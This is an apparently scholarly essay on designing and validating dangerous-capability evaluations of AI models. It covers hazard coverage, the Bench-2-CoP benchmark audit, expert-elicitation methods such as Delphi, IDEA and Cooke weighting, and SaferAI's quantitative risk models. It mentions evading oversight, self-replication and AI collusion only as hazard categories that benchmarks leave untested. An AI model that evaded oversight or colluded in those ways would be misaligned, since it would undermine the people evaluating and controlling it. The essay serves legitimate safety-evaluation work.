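Coverage is the number of hazard paths that the tasks represent, divided by the total number of paths in the hazard space. An evaluator can count the first number, at least roughly, but nobody knows the second, because the hazard space includes paths that no one has thought of. A set of tasks that represents 12 paths through a network covers 80 percent of the paths if 15 exist and 20 percent if 60 exist, and the test results are the same in both cases.

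Even with a complete list, coverage depends on where someone draws the line between one hazard and the next. Suppose the official's tests cover 12 of the 15 routes on her list. If she splits one untested route into five variants, her coverage falls from 80 percent to 63 percent (12 of 19), although neither the tests nor the danger has changed. Hazards also differ in importance, so a set that covers 14 of 15 routes may omit the one that most insiders would use. She could weight the routes, but she would need to know how likely and how harmful each one is.

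Gekker and colleagues ask, more practically, how to verify that a suite has enough similar tasks that a model failing all of them would probably fail the tasks left out. Statisticians can answer this for random samples. If a model fails all 60 tasks in a random sample from the hazard space, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed at less than 5 percent of the whole. However, drawing a random sample requires a list of tasks to draw from. In practice, evaluators choose tasks that are safe, feasible and familiar to experts, and a model that fails those may not fail the others. Even 5 percent of a large hazard space could contain several complete paths to harm.

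### Comparing benchmarks with a list of risks

When the full set of hazards is unknown, auditors can measure coverage against a published list instead. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used the list in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers of the most powerful models should assess. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers, excluded tests of pure coding and mathematics, and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five appear in the developers' documents. The researchers added the sixth, *Humanity's Last Exam*, to see whether newer, expert-written questions would match the list better.

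The researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, and three language models labelled the same sample. The model that agreed most with the researchers then labelled the full set. Its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Five of the 22 categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks.

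| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 104,640 on hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 1,857 on a tendency to use capabilities harmfully |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 1,353 on lawlessness |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 813 on misalignment |

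The paper's coverage percentages are shares of questions, not of hazards. The figure for manipulation means that 88 percent of the questions in the six benchmarks were labelled as relevant to it, not that they test 88 percent of the ways to manipulate people. The benchmarks consist largely of factual questions, and the labelling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, which counts towards manipulation. Adding another hundred thousand trivia questions would raise the figure for manipulation and lower the one for cyber offence, without changing how well the set tests for either.

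Even these low figures probably overstate coverage. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions under weapons are about such weapons, and only 31 of the questions under cyber offence are about offensive cyber capabilities. Nearly all of the loss-of-control questions are classed as misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories.

The check on the labelling is weak for these rare categories. If the model's counts are about right, a sample of 597 questions would most likely contain none on weapons or cyberattacks, so the agreement figures come mainly from common categories such as bias. An undercount of several thousand questions would probably have shown up in the sample. The check therefore supports the general finding that these categories are rare, but not the exact count of 17.

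The choice of benchmarks limits the audit more than the labelling does. The paper's table of benchmarks that developers use includes SecureBio's biological tests, which both OpenAI and Anthropic report, but these tests are not among the six benchmarks audited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that names purpose-built tests of virology, laboratory protocols and hacking. UK AISI's RepliBench tests self-replication, for which the audit found no questions.

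Prandi and colleagues reply that they meant to compare the code's requirements with the benchmarks developers most commonly disclose, and that confidential testing by outside specialists is not part of public accountability. This is a fair answer about confidential tests, but SecureBio's tests appear in the same public documents as the others. The audit gives good support to the conclusion that a developer cannot satisfy the code with general benchmarks alone, but much less to the paper's broader claim that the field is not testing for the capabilities that worry safety researchers most.

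Estimates of coverage depend on which benchmarks are reviewed. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position, reviewed specialised safety benchmarks under the same four risks. It describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and the evaluation of harmful manipulation as still in its early stages. In the *Bench-2-CoP* table, which counts questions in general benchmarks, manipulation has by far the most questions and cyber offence is near the bottom. Both accounts can be correct because they cover different kinds of benchmarks, but a regulator who read only one could fund new tests in the wrong area.

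The code's list is also an awkward denominator. It is not exhaustive, so a benchmark with questions in all 22 categories could still miss a hazard that the drafters left out. Its entries differ greatly in size and kind. Processing images and sound counts as one capability, and so does everything a model can do with four classes of weapons. The six benchmarks cover 17 of the 22 categories, or 77 percent, although one of the 17 (autonomy) has only five questions. The list contains no actors or paths, and the code doesn't specify which capabilities lead to which of the four risks, so Prandi and colleagues had to make that link themselves. They counted the lawlessness questions under both weapons and cyber offence, but another team might have counted them under neither. Such lists also change, and Vanschoren worked from the code's third draft.

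A longer list would reveal more omissions. One that Zhang mentions, a repository at MIT, contains more than 1,700 risks from the literature. But it includes only risks that researchers have written about, and the percentage of them that a set of tasks covers would depend on how finely researchers divided each risk.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and how well they understand it, instead of using a list of hazards. In 170 of them, predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts, are used to test for familiar risks. Another 33 test for new forms of a risk that researchers already anticipate. Five test for problems that are well documented elsewhere but that safety testers rarely consider, such as the drop in a model's performance on data unlike its training data.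 Only two test for failures that nobody predicted.

These are shares of benchmarks, so they do not mean that existing tests cover 1 percent of unknown risks. One good open-ended search could find more of those risks than a hundred fixed question sets. The same review found that only 72 of the benchmarks document their blind spots, and Yu and colleagues recommend that all of them do so. Documenting blind spots takes little effort and does not require knowing the total number of hazards. If the official knows that a cyber suite contains no insider scenarios, she can look for another test without knowing what share of all attacks is missing.

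### Forty right answers against fifty

Even if a set covers the right hazards, a total score may not show which of them a model can handle. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that each answer 100 questions, in 10 groups of 10. One model answers 4 questions correctly in every group, for a total of 40. The other answers all 10 correctly in five groups and none in the other five, for a total of 50.

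| Way of scoring | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Total correct | 40 | 50 |
| Groups with every answer correct | 0 | 5 |
| Groups with at least 4 correct | 10 | 5 |
| Lowest score in any group | 4 | 0 |

In the original example, the groups stand for different measures of risk. The specialist does well on accuracy and novelty but scores zero on potential damage and uplift, so its 50 points may come from correct, original answers that would not help anyone cause harm.

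The comparison is also unclear if the groups are ten essential steps of one attack. Suppose a model's score in a group is its chance of completing that step. An attacker who relies on the specialist for every step never succeeds, because it always fails at five of them. With the generalist, he succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4^10). If he can recognise a failure and try each step up to five times, his chance of success rises to 45 percent with the generalist but stays at zero with the specialist.

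The ranking changes if the attacker already has some of the skills. With one try per step, an attacker who can already do the five steps the specialist fails will succeed every time with the specialist's help, but only 1 percent of the time with the generalist's. If he can instead do the five steps at which the specialist excels, the specialist adds nothing. Evaluators therefore can't tell from totals of 40 and 50 which model is more dangerous unless they know which steps the attacker can already do.

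An evaluator can keep this information by reporting a score for each group, but each score is then based on fewer answers. In the pilot of the bacterial benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues reported results for nine categories, and the share of answers that reached the cautious threshold on all three scales ranged from 0 to 16 percent. The percentages reported for the lowest-scoring category are consistent with a group of only 29 answers, which would be too few to rule out a true rate of almost 10 percent.

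### Estimating the steps nobody listed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch is marked, the lake probably holds about twice as many fish as they marked. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two reviewers have inspected it separately.

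An evaluator could use the same method on lists of attack steps. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose two panels of experts work separately. One lists 40 steps, the other lists 30, and 20 steps appear on both lists. The second panel found half of the first panel's steps. If it found half of all steps, its 30 steps imply a total of 60:

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

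Here the two n's are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of steps that appear on both. Together the panels listed 50 different steps, which leaves an estimated 10 unlisted. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and with lists of this size the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The method assumes that the panels work independently and that every step is equally easy to think of. Experts who trained on the same literature break both assumptions, because they all remember the well-documented steps. Suppose an attack has 100 possible steps, of which 50 are well documented and 50 are obscure. Each panel lists 70 percent of the documented steps and 10 percent of the obscure ones, for a total of 40. About 25 steps will appear on both lists, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 25, or 64 steps. The panels have listed 55 between them, so the evaluator believes that 9 are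 missing when the true number is 45. If every step on the shorter list also appears on the longer one, the method estimates that nothing is missing, even if the lists overlap only because both panels read the same textbook.

Recruiting panels from different professions reduces this problem but can cause the opposite one. If microbiologists list laboratory steps and former police officers list ways to avoid arrest, the lists will share little and the estimate will be too high. Lists of 40 and 30 items with only 5 in common would imply a total of 240. The experts behind the bacterial task list each started with the parts they knew best, so a small overlap between them would partly reflect how they divided the work. Ackerman and colleagues don't report how many experts named each task, so readers cannot make even a rough estimate.

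The method is most useful as a warning that the list is incomplete. If panels with similar backgrounds produce an estimate of 10 missing steps, the true number is probably higher, and the evaluator should keep looking. An estimate of zero from the same panels is poor evidence that the list is complete. The estimate doesn't identify the missing steps, and it cannot account for a route that no panel member could have imagined.

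### Broad sets and deep tasks

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between testing many paths lightly and testing a few thoroughly. The main argument for breadth is that nobody knows where the next model will improve. A broad set is also more likely to include the path an unusual attacker would take.

Cost is more an argument for automated tests than for broad ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse biological requests, argues that studies of how much AI helps real people are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests that run on models alone. A developer can repeat an automatic test on every new version of a model. SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (2026) also recommends automatic scoring, but its design is closer to depth than breadth. Its tasks should correspond to the steps of a path to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate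 a model's chance of completing the whole path.

Ackerman and colleagues argue that a broad but shallow set of questions can understate a model's risk or exaggerate its improvement. A model might answer only 25 percent of the questions on practical know-how, but those answers might together amount to nearly complete instructions for one dangerous task. And if 20 questions depend on the same ability, a model that gains that ability appears to have made 20 separate advances.

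A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information such overlapping questions lose. If n questions fall into groups of k, and answers within a group have a correlation of r, the set gives about as much information on average performance as this number of unrelated questions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 100 questions in groups of 10 provide about as much information as 18 independent questions. Gekker and colleagues still want some overlap between tasks. A capable model can fail a task because of a hidden assumption in it, and a weak one can succeed by luck, so evaluators can use similar tasks to check each other. Ten similar tasks measure one ability more reliably, but an evaluator should not count them as covering ten hazards.

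A large set of tasks isn't necessarily broad either. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, accounts for 115,700 of the questions in the *Bench-2-CoP* audit, and none of them tests self-replication or the evasion of oversight. A set with many questions on one hazard can still miss parts of it. In the same audit, a single specialised benchmark supplied 96.4 percent of the questions on bias, so the coverage of bias depends almost entirely on the nine protected characteristics that the benchmark's makers chose.

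Spreading tasks thinly also makes each result less reliable. If a model can complete a path one time in five, it will fail a single task on that path 80 percent of the time and fail all of ten independent tasks 11 percent of the time. But a model that fails all ten may still complete a different path. Evaluators who test only the path that experts consider most likely also rely on the shared literature that makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

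Whether depth or breadth is better depends on what the evaluator wants to show. One deep test can be enough to show that a model can complete a dangerous path, but showing that it can't complete any path requires breadth, unless all the paths share a step that the model fails. Shared steps are therefore the best places to spend a limited budget on deep tests, provided there really is no way around them.

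Gekker and colleagues say that a single excellent evaluation rarely supports a conclusion, and that many poor ones usually don't either. Prandi and colleagues propose two remedies: a single benchmark that covers the EU code evenly, and a collection of specialised tests for the worst gaps. They think the collection may be more practical.

Evaluators can also combine breadth and depth by testing in stages. Vanschoren recommends reserving the more rigorous and costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This saves money, but a model that doesn't meet the trigger never takes the deeper tests, so evaluators have to choose the trigger carefully. With a trigger of 45 correct answers, the specialist would go on to the deeper tests and the generalist would not, even though only the generalist has some ability at every step. A developer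 who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect could give the deeper tests to a model that scores high in any one group or moderately in all of them. More harmless models would then take the deeper tests, but each false alarm would cost only as much as another test.

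## How expert judgement is gathered and combined without consensus

Specialists shape most of a dangerous-capability evaluation. They name the routes an attacker might take, identify the bottlenecks and help set the score that should cause alarm. They often disagree, and without ground truth nobody can show who is right, so an evaluator needs a procedure for combining their opinions into a task list or a probability. These procedures differ mainly in whether they try to reduce the disagreement or record it.

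### Anonymous rounds

The best-known procedure is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, each expert reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate with reasons, without consulting the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, the points of agreement and the reasoning behind the outliers. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

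Suppose the infrastructure official asks ten network engineers how often an insider using a certain model would reach the restricted machine. In an open meeting, the junior engineers might defer to the most senior one. Delphi prevents this by hiding who gave which answer. It can also remove disagreement that arises only because the engineers interpreted the question differently, for instance if half pictured an insider with a week and the other half pictured one with an hour.

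The summary also creates pressure to conform. Suppose an engineer answers 40 percent and then learns that the median is 10 percent. She may lower her estimate because a colleague made a good argument or because she doesn't want to be the odd one out, and nobody can tell which from her new number. A narrower spread is therefore weak evidence that the group's estimate has become more accurate. The written reasons help a little, because a reader can check whether the people who changed their estimates cited a new fact.

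### Discussion without agreement

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified form of Delphi. Experts study a question and answer it alone, discuss one another's answers, and then answer again alone. An analyst combines the final answers mathematically. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol with a hacking benchmark in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, not to produce a consensus. Clearing up the wording takes effort because, according to the online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

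To reduce overconfidence, IDEA also asks each expert for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Experts choose different confidence levels, so an analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. If an engineer's best guess is 20 percent and she is 60 percent confident in a range of 10 to 30, the analyst can stretch the range by 90/60 to get a 90 percent range of 5 to 35. This method of stretching is only a convention, but without it, an expert who gave a narrow range with low confidence could look more certain than one who gave a wider range with high confidence.

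Nuclear regulators have used expert panels on a much larger scale. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* traces the need for them to 1966, when experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers around it. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but improbable enough, which required numbers. The Reactor Safety Study supplied some in 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partially rejected them in 1979. Even so, the numbers let reviewers audit safety claims by criticising particular assumptions or data sources.

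A later study of five American plants, NUREG-1150, used several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of parameters over several years, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The experts received training in probability and heard the competing evidence. Each then gave a separate probability distribution, and the analysts averaged these with equal weights. The experts did not have to agree, and one who expected a much worse outcome than the others still affected the result.

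In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States and got very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee investigated and concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such studies were procedural. Its guidance for expert panels distinguishes proponents, who argue for one model, from evaluators, who must weigh all the defensible models, including ones they reject. Separate reviewers monitor the process.

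Under this guidance, experts can disagree about how strong the next earthquake will be. In the most formal version, they try to agree that the combined distribution fairly represents the views of the informed technical community. A panel that chose tasks this way would list the routes an insider might take and give each a weight. Its members would try to agree that the list includes every route a competent colleague could defend, rather than vote on the most likely one. This is more work than a vote, and the panel can still miss a route that nobody in the profession has considered.

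### Averages and weights

The simplest way to combine probabilities is a weighted average:

$$P = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Np_N$$

Each p is one expert's estimate, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose five engineers put the insider's chance of success at 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent. With equal weights, the average is 20 percent. If the official trusts the first two engineers most and weights the five estimates at 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average falls to 13 percent.

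The median of the five estimates is 10 percent, half the equal-weight average, because it ignores how far the highest estimate is from the rest. This protects the result from a careless answer, but it can also discard a warning from the one engineer who may know something the others don't. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports medians from a panel of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. The specialists above the median could all have answered 20 percent without changing either figure. Evaluators should report the spread of answers alongside any combined number.

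### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the "classical model" to measure experts' reliability instead of taking it on trust. Experts answer the questions that matter, along with calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four bands.

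If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to ten calibration questions should fall into the expert's four bands about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from these counts at least as much as that expert did. The table gives the scores for three invented experts.

| Expert | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
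|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight:

$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i \ \text{ if } C_i \geq \alpha, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

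Here C is the calibration score, I is the information score and α is the cut-off. Expert C would have very little influence, however distinguished he is, because his 90 percent ranges missed the true value six times in ten. This would hold even if his ranges were three times as informative as A's.

This method keeps disagreement among the experts who pass but excludes the rest. With only ten questions, luck strongly affects who passes. Expert B missed one more answer than Expert A, and her score is less than half of his. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more of the ten answers about 7 percent of the time.

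The best evidence that these weights help comes from tests on held-out questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) took 33 studies that had used the method, calculated the weights from part of each study's calibration questions, and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines accuracy and informativeness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did somewhat better on statistical accuracy alone. Robert Clemen's earlier check of fewer studies found no reliable advantage. Together, these results are only moderate support for using performance weights in safety decisions, where a range that is too narrow can be worse than one that is too wide.

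These tests also cover only questions with known answers. They show that experts who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on similar ones, which is useful if the target question is also similar. The official could ask her engineers how many of last year's authorised intrusion tests went undetected, or how long a past practice exercise took. Good answers would show that an engineer knows networks and doesn't overstate his certainty, but they would be much weaker evidence that he can predict what an insider could do with a new AI model.

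Lorenz and Fritz tested estimation on related questions, using panels of language models playing experts. The panels predicted how often an AI agent succeeded on a hacking benchmark, given other agents' results. With the two most advanced models tested, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. However, the panels' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

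The panels did well mainly because they recognised the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between predictions and results fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Revealing the agents' names produced most of the improvement, up to 0.97 and 0.92. On one benchmark, the largest error occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as is usually the case when assessing a new model. Lorenz and Fritz would reject an estimator that is inaccurate on nearby questions, but one that is accurate on them may still be wrong about the target. The same applies to human experts.

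### Voting on tasks

A panel that chooses tasks often votes on them instead of giving probabilities. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe, who studied tests for job applicants, proposed a simple measure called the content validity ratio. Each expert says whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If n of N experts call it essential, the ratio is:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

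The content validity ratio ranges from −1, when no experts call a task essential, to 1, when all of them do, and is 0 when exactly half do. If 8 of 10 experts call a task essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6.

Lawshe published a table of the minimum ratio for panels of each size. For ten experts the minimum is 0.62, so a task with 8 votes, a ratio of 0.6, fails; it needs 9. Wilson and colleagues recalculated the minimum in 2012 as 0.52, which 8 votes would pass. In 2014, Ayre and Scally used exact probabilities and set it at 0.8, which takes 9 votes. If each expert voted by coin toss, 8 or more would say "essential" 5.5 percent of the time. That is just above the usual limit of 5 percent, so a small change in method decides whether the task stays.

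Whichever table is right, it only tests whether the experts' agreement could be due to chance. If 32 of 40 experts call a task essential, the ratio is again 0.6, but the task passes easily because Lawshe's minimum for 40 experts is only 0.29. The larger panel makes chance a less likely explanation for the agreement, but it does not make the task more essential to an attack.

Using the ratio also means dropping tasks that only a minority of experts consider essential. Ten specialists from quite different fields helped to build the bacterial benchmark by Ackerman and colleagues. If only two members of such a panel understand covert operations, and only those two consider a certain step essential, the ratio is −0.6 and the task is removed, although they are the members best placed to judge. A missing item makes a job test slightly worse, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it could be the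 step at which a model helps most. An evaluator who uses the ratio should therefore review every task that a specialist in the relevant field called essential, even if its ratio is low.

Before counting votes, the evaluator can check whether the experts use the labels consistently. Raw agreement is misleading because people who give nearly everything the same label will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

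$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two experts each call 90 of 100 tasks essential and agree on the label for 84. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.11. If each had called 50 tasks essential and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Related statistics exist for panels of more than two experts.

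A low kappa can mean that the experts disagree about attacks or that they understand "essential" differently, and kappa alone doesn't show which. The labels can still be wrong when kappa is high, because the experts may share mistakes.

### A panel of 272 experts

The largest recent Delphi study in this field covers risks from AI in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, in rounds held in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them, and could change their ratings. For most questions, experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

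Saeri and colleagues handled disagreement in two ways. To judge who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, experts used a five-point scale. Consensus required at least 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to be on the median itself (50 percent in the supplement). For severity, each expert distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers reported the averaged distributions without trying to declare a consensus.

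The experts agreed much more about extreme vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the actor-risk combinations with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference follows from the consensus rule, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half of the experts chose the top rating, whereas a median in the middle can occur when very few experts chose that rating.

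On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 95 percent confidence interval, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of opinion. If all 84 experts who claimed expertise in this area rated it, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. With an average of 21 percent, a spread that wide requires many answers near zero and some very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

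After three rounds, the panel still had no common list of priorities. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent. Each risk would have received 12.5 percent if every expert had picked three at random.

The article gives the final results but not how much the ratings changed between rounds, although the data are public. Any change would be hard to interpret. The survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged took no effort. Also, only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. If those with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the spread of ratings would have narrowed even if no one changed their mind.

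Who is on the panel matters at least as much as the procedure. Of 826 people whom the researchers or other participants invited, 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Experts may also worry most about the risk they study. In earlier research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only 12 members worked for governments, which hold much of the secret information about weapons and attacks.

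An evaluator could use the results to decide which kinds of harm to test first, but not to choose tasks. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a chatbot, and tests for these have almost nothing in common. For disputes that Delphi cannot resolve, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such project, which brought together 22 forecasters and specialists chosen because they disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Recruiting people who disagree makes a panel less likely to appear unanimous merely because its members know each other.

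### From expert estimates to a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how the organisation SaferAI uses expert estimates to connect test scores to harm. They first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In their cyber example this gives 560 combinations, which they reduce to those that are plausible, supported by past cases or likely to change because of AI. They concede that this favours familiar attacks. For each scenario they then estimate four things:

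$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

In an invented example, 10 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 3 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $6 million a year. If a model doubled the chance of success at one essential step, the harm would double to $12 million. SaferAI first estimates the harm without AI, mostly from historical data. As a check, the researchers secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that one expert could spot altered numbers, but not that the nine unaltered ones were right.

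To estimate a model's effect, experts look at a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one the model can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, an attacker's chance of completing a certain step with that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve that maps benchmark scores to probabilities. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol for this. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

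Murray and colleagues preserve disagreement when they combine the experts' estimates. For each run, their computer simulation picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's estimates. Suppose an optimist gives each of an attack's three essential steps a 10 percent chance of success and a pessimist gives each 50 percent. Averaging step by step gives 30 percent for each step, a figure neither expert gave, and 2.7 percent for the whole attack. Keeping each expert's estimates together gives 0.1 percent and 12.5 percent for the whole attack, an average of 6.3 percent. Step-by-step averaging would therefore cut the estimated risk by more than half.

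The method still treats some connected quantities as separate. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* points out that attackers would probably make more attempts if attacks became more profitable, but modelling this link would require experts to estimate even more numbers.

### Language models as simulated experts

Because human panels are slow, SaferAI also tried a simulated panel. It gave a single language model five profiles of cybersecurity experts, each with a background, a focus and a typical way of reasoning. One profile described a specialist in simulated attacks who had worked at large companies. For each question, the model analysed the benchmark task, then produced an estimate and checked it for over- or underconfidence. SaferAI took the simple average of the five estimates.

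Murray and colleagues report four checks on the model's estimates. They gave it descriptions of tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and asked how long human teams had needed to solve them. Its answers reflected differences in difficulty. Its estimates of how much a task would help an attacker also rose with the task's difficulty. When they described a more skilled attacker or a stronger defence, the estimates moved in a sensible direction. They also compared the model with two groups of human experts, and its trend and reasoning closely matched those of one group.

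The checks on task difficulty, help for an attacker and changed scenarios test only whether answers move in the right direction, so an estimator that was wrong by a factor of ten could pass them. The comparison with people is more demanding, but the model matched only one of the two groups, and nobody knows which group was right. In another comparison, the simulated experts gave substantially lower estimates than the human experts of how much a model that had mastered Cybench would help an attacker. If the human experts are right, the simulation would make such a model look safer than it is.

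A more basic objection is that five profiles on one language model share the same training data and the same gaps, and a different job description adds no new knowledge. The formula for overlapping test questions applies to them too. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 (the true figure might be higher or lower), five simulated experts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more profiles can never raise that number above 1.25. Close agreement among the five would therefore be very weak evidence that the estimate is right.

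Human experts aren't fully independent either, but they have worked on different systems, and some have seen attacks that nobody has written about. Using several language models from different developers should help more than adding profiles. Lorenz and Fritz tested five models and found that four of them predicted benchmark results about equally well. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether the four made the same mistakes, so it doesn't show how independent they are.

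The practical case for simulated experts is strong when there would otherwise be no estimate. A risk model can contain tens of parameters, each with five levels of capability, and a simulated panel can re-estimate them all when a new AI model or new evidence appears. An analyst can also remove a piece of evidence and see how much the estimate changes, which few human panels would have time for. Human specialists could then concentrate on the few parameters that affect the result most.

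Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to publish predictions before new uplift studies in cybersecurity and then compare them with the results, which would reveal wrong predictions from either people or language models.

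## What expert disagreement shows about the tasks

Delphi, IDEA and performance weights all produce an estimate and a spread, but not the reason for the spread. Suppose that two of the infrastructure official's engineers still disagree after discussion about an insider's chance of reaching the restricted machine. One puts it at 10 percent and the other at 40. The official should find out why before she averages the two figures. The engineers may have read the question differently, believe different things about the network, disagree about what the test shows, or differ over how much risk is tolerable.

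### Wording, facts, tests and acceptable risk

Disagreement about wording is the easiest kind to remove. The official can have each engineer describe the insider in writing, then reword the question and ask again. In a pilot by Murray and colleagues, experts who had to imagine a model that could solve a certain puzzle wanted to know whether the model could solve it once or every time, and in one attempt or several.

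Engineers who picture the same insider may still disagree about facts, such as how often anyone reads the operator's security logs. The official can look that up, but facts about attackers are harder to get, especially in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a biology panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened. Some facts are also harder to estimate than others. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack. The experts differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success at each step, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the number of attackers has no fixed limit.

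The engineers might instead agree about the real plant and disagree about the practice network. One thinks a model that succeeds on the practice network would also succeed in the plant, and the other thinks the network leaves out everything that makes a plant difficult. Running the test another hundred times won't help, because they disagree about what a success shows about the plant. They need evidence that connects the test to something closer to the harm, such as a trial with people or a record of real intrusions.

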